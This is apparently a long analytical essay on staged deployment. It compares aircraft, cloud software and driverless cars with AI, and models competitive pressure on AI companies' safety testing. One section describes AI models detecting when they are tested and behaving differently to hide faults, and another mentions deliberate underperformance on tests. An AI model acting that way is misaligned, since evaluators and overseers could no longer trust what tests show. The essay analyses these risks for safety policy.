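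In early December 2018, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its 30-year life, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA still let the MAX fly because it expected a fix by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months after the first crash, bringing the fleet to 387. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

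The estimate looks damning, but it may also have reassured people in the short term. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 387 had only about a 2 per cent chance of another crash in the seven months before the expected fix:

387 × (7/12) / 9,600 ≈ 0.024.

The second crash came after three months.

The FAA had assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. If only half would, the expected number of crashes before July rises from 0.024 to about 1.2. In late 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, when FAA guidance allowed four. In a real flight, he could have lost the aircraft. This was a strong reason to test more pilots, though one slow response doesn't establish how often pilots would fail.

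Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the company has found no record of telling the FAA about it. The FAA later said that certification "relies on receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers", according to Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing had also pressed airlines not to give pilots simulator training on the MAX. That training might have shown more pilots struggling with the fault.

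After the first crash, Boeing reviewed how it had developed MCAS. It found that it had not analysed what would happen if a single sensor sent false readings, and had not repeated an earlier safety analysis after changing the software. Boeing concluded that neither omission broke the rules, and the FAA agreed. A system can therefore pass every required check without anyone having tested the fault that later causes an accident.

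The FAA has since acted differently. Its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* records that after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency stopped Boeing from expanding production while it investigated. HSToday reports that the FAA also agreed to document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet. A cap on production would have helped in 2018, even if the FAA had been unwilling to ground aircraft already in service.

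### Software updates

Cloud computing companies change their software hundreds of times a day, so they have had far more practice at staging than aircraft makers. Microsoft's Azure first sends an update to a test environment called Stage, then to small groups of machines called Canary and Pilot, then to a lightly used region, a busier region and finally the rest of the world in two halves. If errors rise at any point, automatic checks can stop the update, and an automatic rollback can also restore the last version that worked.

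*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the program that decides when to stop updates to Azure. The program compares faults with the times and places of recent updates, works out which update probably caused them, and decides whether the harm is serious enough to halt it. It runs a quick check on the hour before and after each update, and a slower one that covers 30 days.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software on the machines that run customers' programs. About 92 per cent of its alarms were correct, and no bad update to that software caused a major outage. Gandalf blocked more than 99 per cent of suspicious updates before they reached general use.

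Gandalf also covers the services that customers use to manage their machines. For these, Li, Cheng and colleagues report a recall of 99.8 per cent, which should mean the share of bad updates that Gandalf caught. But their counts suggest that this share was about 95 per cent. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of 39 real faults. The reported figure matches the share of the more than 1,200 approved updates that were sound.

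Ninety-five per cent is still very good, but the two figures measure different things. When bad updates are rare, nearly every update that passes a gate will be sound, even if the gate misses many of the bad ones. A company that has approved a thousand harmless AI systems can't tell from that record how many dangerous ones it would catch.

People sometimes overruled Gandalf. When it stopped one update at the Canary stage, the team responsible said the errors had nothing to do with them, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the Pilot stage, where the additional evidence led the team to investigate. They found that the update had caused the errors.

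Faults that don't appear immediately are harder to catch. One update made machines crash between 24 and 72 hours after installation, and Gandalf correctly traced the crashes to it. Another update accidentally deleted a folder, which caused no failure until a customer's own update tried to use the folder. Gandalf wrongly attributed that failure to the customer's update.

Google had a much larger failure of this type in June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reprints the full incident report. On 29 May, Google added new code to the system that checks whether each request to its cloud services is within the customer's limits. Google released the code region by region without trouble. The code contained a serious bug, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

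On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google copies policies around the world within seconds, so every region ran faulty code almost at once and the system began crashing. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code within 40. Google concluded that it should have put the new feature behind a flag, which lets engineers turn on a feature in one region at a time, and that staging would then have caught the bug.

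The rollout had staged the code but not the change that activated it. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by releasing a model carefully over several months and then giving every copy a new tool on the same day. To avoid this, it would have to stage access to each new resource separately from the model.

Microsoft had a similar failure that October, when Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to customers' websites, sent out an incompatible configuration. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that the configuration passed the health check at every stage because the crash came later, during a clean-up task. By then the system had saved it as the "last known good" copy used for rollback, so Microsoft could not recover in its usual way. Reloading the settings took about four and a half hours.

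Microsoft had designed the rollout to take five to ten minutes, which left little time for a delayed fault to appear. It lengthened the rollout to about 45 minutes and moved the clean-up before the health check. Three weeks earlier, its safeguards had blocked another bad configuration, but engineers bypassed them during a manual repair and caused an outage in parts of Europe and Africa.

### Failures that appear only at full load

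In June, one of Google's largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, much longer than smaller regions. All the crashed programs restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on. Engineers had to slow the restarts before the region could recover.

Software engineers call a failure metastable when it keeps itself going after its original cause has gone. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, and that once overloaded it answers so slowly that users give up and try again twice. At a normal load of 300 requests a second, a brief fault raises the load to at most

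300 × 3 = 900,

which the service can still handle, so it recovers by itself. At a normal load of 800, the same fault raises the load to 2,400. The service stays overloaded, users keep retrying, and the failure continues even after someone fixes the fault.

So a small stage can pass despite a fault that would bring down the full system, and running it for longer wouldn't reveal the fault. Engineers have to test at high load, or limit retries so that the load can't multiply.

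Failures can also spread between separate locations. In October 2026, a power cut disabled one of Google's three data-centre zones in London. According to Google Cloud (2026), work moved automatically to the other two zones and overloaded parts of them, although Google designs its regional services to survive the loss of a zone.

Large groups of AI agents might fail similarly. Ten agents that pass on each other's mistakes may do little damage before someone corrects the errors, while ten thousand could spread a mistake faster than people can correct it. This is speculation about AI, but it is a good reason not to assume that a trial with a few agents predicts what many will do.

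### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars resemble AI agents more than drugs or aircraft do, because they act on their own among the public. They also show that two companies under the same regulators can end up in very different positions.

In August 2023, California let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, offer paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city had asked the state to set safety requirements first and expand the service gradually, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

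California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, about ten weeks after the expansion. The DMV acted partly because of the accident, but it also wrote in its suspension order that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover when they met the day after the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded over a longer period. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, added other cities, and began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human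 drivers.

This is strong evidence about ordinary injuries but weaker evidence about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect human drivers to have about three in 270 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison. We also can't learn much about unusual places, such as freeway construction sites, from an average over all of Waymo's driving.

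After Waymo cars drove into construction zones in May 2026, California imposed a restriction and Waymo made changes. Three Waymo cars later entered an active construction closure south of San Francisco, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another car tried to pass a police vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the incidents an imminent hazard to public safety.

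Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too, for the second time that year. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had offered them. Its cars kept running on city streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of them before it had a fix.

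The freeway ban shows that staging partly failed and partly worked. Despite Waymo's years of city driving, freeways exposed a new problem, and the company's first fix failed. But the problem appeared in only a few places before anyone was reported hurt, and the regulator could ban freeway driving alone. Cruise's regulator had fewer options because the fault had already injured someone and the company had withheld the information needed to judge it.

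### Which of these conditions AI shares

Staged rollouts worked best where faults showed quickly, harm stayed local, people could go back to an earlier version, and someone with no stake in the product could stop the rollout, though no field met all four conditions.

| Field | How soon faults show | How far one failure spreads | What people can reverse | Who can refuse the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
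| Drugs | Weeks to decades | The people taking the drug, possibly millions | They can stop sales but can't undo injuries | A national regulator |
| Airliners | Often years, because failures are rare | One flight at a time | They can ground the fleet | National regulators |
| Cloud software | Mostly within an hour | One region, unless regions share data | They can usually restore an earlier version within hours | The company itself |
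| Driverless cars | Days to months | One stretch of road at a time | They can withdraw the cars from a city or type of road | State regulators |
| Advanced AI | Minutes for common faults, unknown for hidden ones | All users, and any system that an agent can reach | They can withdraw a hosted model but not downloaded copies | Mostly the developer |

Common faults in AI show up quickly, as they do in cloud software, because a popular model answers more queries in a day than any drug trial has patients. But if a model gradually made its users worse at judging evidence, or more dependent on the model, the harm could go unnoticed for as long as Vioxx's did, because people would attribute it to other causes.

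The most important condition for preventing catastrophe is that each failure does only local harm, and this is becoming less true of AI. Staged rollouts of drugs, aircraft and cars can miss latent failures and still leave the public mostly unharmed, because each failure reaches a limited number of people and the rest can learn from it. The harm is similarly limited when a chatbot gives one person bad advice, but harm from an agent with network access can spread further, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Copies of a model also share its faults, just as every 737 MAX had MCAS and every Google region received the same blank policy.

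AI companies can withdraw a hosted model quickly. When a change to the safety filter for Google's Gemini models caused an outage in February 2026, engineers reversed it and restored service in about two hours. But a company that withdraws a model usually goes back to its predecessor, which came from similar data and training methods and may have the same hidden fault. Microsoft had a similar problem with its contaminated backup.

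An outside regulator is the easiest of these conditions to add, but it may not be enough by itself. The FAA and the California DMV both had the power to stop a rollout, but both depended on the company to tell them what had gone wrong. The DMV did better partly because it treated the missing information as a reason to suspend the permits. AI regulators would probably need their own access to models and logs as well as the power to refuse a release.

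### Drugs and aircraft don't respond to tests

AI models can often detect when they are being tested and may behave differently then, whereas a drug or a faulty sensor behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. This is the main objection to comparing AI with older technologies, and it means that the record of those technologies probably overstates how well staging would work against a model that hides its faults. Drugs can't hide their faults in this way, yet about a third of the 222 drugs still had a risk that emerged after FDA approval.

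The companies that make these products do respond to tests, however. Volkswagen wrote software to cheat on emissions tests, Boeing didn't pass on an alarming simulator result, and Cruise left out the worst part of an accident when describing it. Regulators have long dealt with this kind of strategic behaviour through surprise inspections, independent measurements and penalties for concealment. Inspections and measurements might carry over to AI models, but penalties work on people who fear losing money or going to prison, and there is little reason to expect a model to react the same way.

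AI testers also have some advantages over drug researchers. They can put the same model through the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail if they wish, whereas nobody can give one patient both Vioxx and a placebo over the same three years. They can also examine the model's internal workings. Developers can use these methods, which no earlier industry had, to look for models that recognise tests, but the methods don't remove that problem.

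The objection hardly applies to failures that involve no concealment. In 2026, AI companies left internet connections open by mistake, misread alerts and continued tests after the first warning signs. Engineers at Microsoft, Google and Boeing would recognise all of these problems. The remedies they learned, such as making safeguards impossible to bypass and stopping expansion after a first serious failure, should work about as well for AI.

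## Whether companies keep to their stages when rivals press

The remedies that engineers learned all take time. A company that holds a model back while its rivals keep releasing theirs may lose customers, staff and investors, so it has a reason to shorten a stage or to decide that a warning sign isn't serious. Economists have modelled this choice, and records since 2024 show what AI companies do when they face it.

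### What a rival does to the value of waiting

At 20 per cent volatility, the standard advice is to wait until a project is worth twice its cost. This assumes that nobody else will take the project first. If the first firm to invest captures the whole market, each firm wants to invest just before the other, so both plan to invest earlier and earlier until investing barely breaks even.

Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied two firms that can each pay a fixed cost to start research towards the same patent. The patent's value changes randomly over time, discoveries arrive at random, and only the first firm to make the discovery gets the patent. If discoveries come almost as soon as research begins, a lone firm should wait until the patent is worth twice the cost of the research. With two firms, competition removes the value of waiting, and the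 first invests as soon as the patent is worth the cost.

When discoveries take longer, both firms may wait, perhaps even longer than a lone firm would. If one firm moves first, it starts a race, because its rival could now lose the patent at any time and has less reason to wait. Each firm can foresee this, so neither wants to begin. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end. Mutual delay is more likely when the patent's value is volatile, interest rates are high and breakthroughs are slow enough that a head start is worth little.

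This offers limited comfort to anyone who hopes that competing AI companies will hold back. A new AI system can win customers within weeks, which makes a head start valuable. Even where mutual delay is possible, the model has another outcome in which one firm rushes only because it fears that the other will. When mutual delay ends, both firms invest at once, so a long period of restraint could end in hurried work. In the model, either firm can lose at most its research spending, so it doesn't show what happens when a mistake could ruin everyone.

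### When both sides would suffer the catastrophe

The finance scholar David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large shared danger need not make both sides careful. He models two states racing to build AGI, but he expects the result to hold with more players, including companies.

A one-period simplification of his model shows why. The first player to deploy gains V and pays a cost I. The other gets S, whatever share of the prize is left. Deployment causes a catastrophe with probability p, and both players then lose D. The expected payoffs are

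leader: V − I − pD

follower: S − pD.

Leading is better than following when V is greater than I + S. The expected harm from catastrophe, pD, cancels out of this comparison because it appears in both payoffs. But deployment is worthwhile for the leader only when V is greater than I + pD.

If I is 10, S is 0, p is 0.1 and D is 1,000, the players race once V passes 10, even though deploying loses money on average until V reaches 110. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling D to 2,000 extends it from 10 to 210. In his full model, the leader collects V only if there is no catastrophe, and with D at 1,000 the region runs from about 11 to 122.

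Suppose V is 50. The leader can expect to lose 60 and the follower 100, but if neither player deploys, both get zero. Racing at this value therefore makes sense only for a player who expects the other to deploy anyway. Tan assumes this, because he is modelling a race already under way in which the rival accelerates by default. If each player were confident that the other would hold back, neither would want to deploy until V reached 110.

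The cancellation also requires that stepping aside does nothing to reduce the danger. Tan's model does allow safety research to lower the chance of catastrophe over time, but it compares leading with following at the same moment, so the same p appears on both sides. Suppose instead that a player who steps aside gives the world a few more months of research before the rival deploys, and that the chance of catastrophe is then q. Racing now starts when V is greater than

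I + S + (p − q)D.

| Chance of catastrophe if the rival deploys instead | V at which racing starts, D = 1,000 | V at which racing starts, D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 10 | 10 |
| 8% | 30 | 50 |
| 5% | 60 | 110 |
| 11% (a less careful rival) | 0 | −10 |

Cutting the chance from 10 to 8 per cent triples the value at which racing starts, and a larger catastrophe then does deter the players from racing. So the cancellation is exact only in a special case. It remains a good approximation if the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system a few weeks later, which may describe two companies with similar models fairly well.

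The last row of the table is more worrying. A player who thinks its rival is less careful has an extra reason to go first, and the reason gets stronger as the potential catastrophe gets larger. Rivals can all believe they are the safest, even though they can't all be right. Tan calls this extra reason the saviour premium and cites public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that justify taking part in the race on roughly these grounds.

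Tan also predicts that a survivable disaster would do little to slow the race, because it would raise everyone's estimate of D without changing who gains from going first. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face incident are slight evidence against this. But pausing was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead, and Tan's prediction concerns the final decision to deploy AGI.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. In the first, a company would have to put up a large deposit before deploying and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would pay, so this cost doesn't cancel out between the rivals. In the second, the winner would share its gains with the loser, which makes coming second less frightening. Nobody could pay the ideal deposit in Tan's model, which depends on twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller one would still help.

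### When restraint can hold

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c.

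A country that accelerates alone therefore gains

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

and pays c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24. When c is below 24, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 24, a country that expects restraint from its rival has nothing to gain by breaking it, so restraint is stable.

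But mutual acceleration is stable too, however large c is. Once the rival is accelerating, a country incurs c whatever it does, so c drops out of its decision, as the catastrophe does in Tan's model. The two models therefore disagree less than they seem to. A high enough risk can keep two cautious players from starting a race, but it doesn't by itself stop a race already under way. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the contest between states a trust dilemma for a similar reason, and concludes that cooperation is the better strategy.

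Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone makes a net gain of 14 if AGI arrives. When the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a round, restraint is stable if a cautious country earns at least 1.6 more per round in ordinary income than it would by breaking away. When the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 14 more. For companies, the ordinary income might come from customers who prefer reliable products. That income matters less as AGI seems closer, so companies should be most tempted to abandon staged deployment at the stages that matter most.

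In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, and can pause entirely. Safety research advances steadily, and there is a risk of disaster only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. The firms can't sustain restraint if the risk is low. They can if it is high, and racing at full speed is then no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome is possible. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival races regardless earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing, so it races too, even though both firms would earn more if both slowed down.

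High risk restrains firms in this model because a leader that slows down makes everyone safer for a while. The result is more hopeful than Tan's on this point, and the model probably describes companies with years of development ahead of them better than it describes two rivals close to finishing.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when a firm can hide its progress until it deploys. The longer the gap between building a model and deploying it, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond, and the harder mutual restraint becomes. A long internal stage in a staged deployment creates such a gap. A company that spends six months testing a model in private may be behaving responsibly, but its rivals can't tell whether it is testing or racing. Cautious companies could reduce the problem by disclosing what their internal models can do.

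*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found almost the reverse. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. More teams and greater enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. So can more information. Each team chooses its precautions only once, so if it learns it is slightly behind, its only way to catch up is to choose weaker ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other over time and reward restraint with restraint. Openness helps if companies use it that way, but it could easily do harm if they use it only to judge how fast they must move to keep up.

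Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies numerically. He starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, companies at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. He then calculates how much the companies would slow down if they chose a single rule, binding on all of them, to maximise their joint profit.

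| Arrangement | Time taken (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 per cent from the scenario and set the strength of the contest so that three racing companies would take 18 months. The model illustrates how much rivalry can distort a decision about delay. In it, companies under a common rule would accept another month's delay if it removed a small amount of danger, while a racing company would require it to remove 33 times as much.

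In the model, companies also use up part of any gain in safety. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent, partly because companies would respond by putting more computing power into making their AI stronger. Better gates could have a similar effect if a company that trusts its tests feels free to move faster between gates. One company slowing down alone also achieves much less than a rule that binds every company.

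### Shorter tests

If the models are roughly right, companies under pressure might keep all their stages but spend less time on each. Former and current OpenAI staff have described this happening there.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*) that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week that May to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. Staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

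Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, April 2025) that staff and outside groups now had days to assess new models, instead of months. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, but some testers of the later model o3 had less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

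The two-month figure allows a rough estimate of how much efficiency the company would need. Suppose that testers find a particular dangerous ability at a steady rate, and take 60 days on average. The chance that they find it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/60).

That is about 95 per cent in six months and 11 per cent in a week. To do as well in a week as in six months, they would have to search about 26 times as fast. Automation can easily provide that speedup for a test that asks a model a fixed list of questions. It is much harder to achieve when an expert has to try things out, notice something odd and follow it up.

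According to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company revised days after the Financial Times report, the change came about because new reasoning methods let it improve its models with less training. It therefore releases models more often and needs tests that keep pace. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, which measure stand-ins for dangerous abilities. Slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts, check whether the automated tests are right. The internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for a slower investigation before a particular release, but it doesn't have to.

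This arrangement is sensible if the stand-ins are good. It also lets a hurried company, without breaking its own rules, skip the part of the process most likely to find something unexpected.

### Clauses that loosen commitments

Under the same revision, OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

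The argument for the clause is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If anyone can already download a model that helps with biological weapons, one company's filters will stop few people who want that help. The argument is much weaker when the danger lies in the system itself. If two companies each deploy a system with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 9.75 per cent, so the second system nearly doubles the risk. The condition about overall risk should rule this out, but the company itself judges whether the condition holds, and it would gain from loosening its rules.

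The last condition requires OpenAI to remain more careful than the rival it is responding to, so the clause can't by itself start an endless decline in standards. It does let the least careful serious competitor determine how far OpenAI's standards can fall.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. A later version added a footnote similar to OpenAI's clause. In May 2025, shortly before releasing the first model that needed its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered model theft by some of its own employees. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (TIME, February 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as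 saying that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises regular public reports on risk and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The reports may prove quite useful. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop because keeping it had become a disadvantage, which is when such a promise is most useful.

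A revised framework is not always a weaker one, and counting only the deletions can be misleading. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it stopped treating persuasion as a severe risk and moved it to other policies. But it also began tracking AI that speeds up AI research as a separate risk, and listed deliberate underperformance on tests as a subject for further study.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores aren't only due to unattainable criteria.

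Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks leave companies discretion over major steps like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider", and don't make clear who has the final decision. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warn could lower standards across the industry. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some commitments had grown weaker without a clear explanation.

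The grades cover companies' written commitments, and their practice may be better or worse. OpenAI's decisions to stop work in 2026 went further than a reader could have predicted from a phrase like "may consider". Still, vague wording makes it hard to see when a company weakens its practice. For example, a company that never said how long a stage would last can halve it without breaking a promise.

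### Pauses, auditors and laws

There is also some evidence that companies hold back even when rivals press. In 2026 OpenAI halted important work twice and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra weeks after releasing the model's predecessor, though its rivals were free to continue. If OpenAI had put speed above everything, it would have released the model and fixed it later.

Outside checks are also increasing. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work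 before they know what standards to apply.

An auditor could discover that a company had cut a stage short or ignored a monitor's alerts, which would be an improvement on relying on former employees to tell a newspaper. But Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limits on how fast companies may develop their models. In his model, the accord lowers risk only to the extent that audits lead to more safety work, and companies still gain as much as before from going faster. It also doesn't bind companies that haven't signed, including all the Chinese developers.

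The law goes a little further. Stelling and colleagues explain that California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers both internal deployment and public release. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose systemic risks. They can meet those duties by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office.

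A leading AI company with sales of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million roughly every 53 minutes, so a fine of that size alone would never justify delaying a launch by a day. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be $300 million for the same company.

The California law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it punishes them for breaking their own frameworks. But a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Quiet weakening of commitments was one of Stelling and colleagues' complaints, and this requirement should make it harder.

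When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, it said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Those practices are voluntary, so if competition leads OpenAI to weaken any of its practices, it will presumably weaken these first.

### Slowing down together

The obvious solution for a company that fears losing its place is to agree with its rivals that all of them will slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace the development of their models so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support, Fudenberg and Koh report, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

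Competition law generally lets a company delay a product on its own, but treats an agreement between competitors to restrict what they sell as a serious offence, which makes a joint slowdown difficult. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

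The subscribers' concern has some merit. Companies that agree to release fewer new models can charge more for the ones they have, and critics of a slowdown argue that it would mainly protect the firms already in front. But the suit might discourage companies from even saying publicly that they would slow down if others did, and such statements are how each could learn that the others are willing. That matters because, in Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint and a race can both be stable, and which one occurs depends entirely on what each side expects of the other.

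Weeds noticed a version of this problem more than twenty years ago. Competition authorities usually approve joint research ventures that promise to carry out projects nobody would otherwise undertake. In her model, a joint venture is most valuable when rivalry would make firms invest too early, because it delays the research. So she thought the authorities might have to change their approach considerably.

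In *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could, for example, make clear that companies may share test results and incident reports, which would help all of them run better stages without setting how fast any of them moves. A limit on speed would be safer coming from a government, because the companies would then be obeying a rule. The rule could also bind companies that hadn't volunteered.

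### How much of this competition explains

Testing at OpenAI became shorter as competition grew, but competition didn't necessarily cause the change. Automation improved over the same period, and replaying past conversations lets the company check far more cases than human testers could. Companies also learned from earlier models. A developer may learn more from a week of testing the fifth model in a series than from a month of testing the first, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those it has already built and tested.

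GPT-4o's release in 2024 is harder to explain this way. The staff who spoke to the Washington Post described a fixed launch date, not a process that had become quicker because it had improved. OpenAI unveiled the model the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Rivalry very probably played some part in the timing, though a company can also rush to meet a date for its own reasons, such as a promise to investors.

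Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause is the clearest case, because a senior figure gave competition as a reason. But a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise would rather blame its rivals than its own priorities. The companies' critics have motives too. Former employees who left because they thought a company was careless may remember its worst launches best, and the Financial Times's sources were mostly anonymous.

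The evidence against erosion is also limited. OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release show that a company will stop when the evidence is clear and the delay is a matter of weeks. But no pause in 2026 tested the situation in Tan's and Gan's models, where the evidence is ambiguous, the delay is long and a rival is about to take the lead.

Outsiders could learn much more about why the time before launch gets shorter if companies routinely published a few facts about each release. These would include the number of days between finishing the model and launching it, the hours human experts spent on it, and the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests caught. If the time before launch fell while the share of faults caught held steady, automation would be the better explanation. If both fell, and fell most in the weeks after a rival's launch, it would be hard to explain the drop by anything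 but competition. The auditors that the six companies have agreed to hire could begin collecting these figures in January.

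## Whether resources build up before the checks are complete

The longer a company takes to launch a finished model, the longer it can use the model before launch to write code, run experiments and direct large amounts of computing power. Whether staged deployment catches a danger in time therefore depends on how many resources the model and the company already have at the time of each check.

### What AI already does inside the companies

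In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the exact share is doubtful, but it probably did rise.

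Claude's share of the coding is much larger. It was 80 per cent in the middle of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September it was above 90 per cent, according to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae reported in October, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing code line by line.

If a safety review in February had approved Claude for use by Anthropic's researchers, the reviewers would have been judging a system that led almost none of the research. Six months later, Claude led a quarter of it. Part of that change came from new models, each of which a company can review separately, but staff can also give more and more work to a model that has already passed review.

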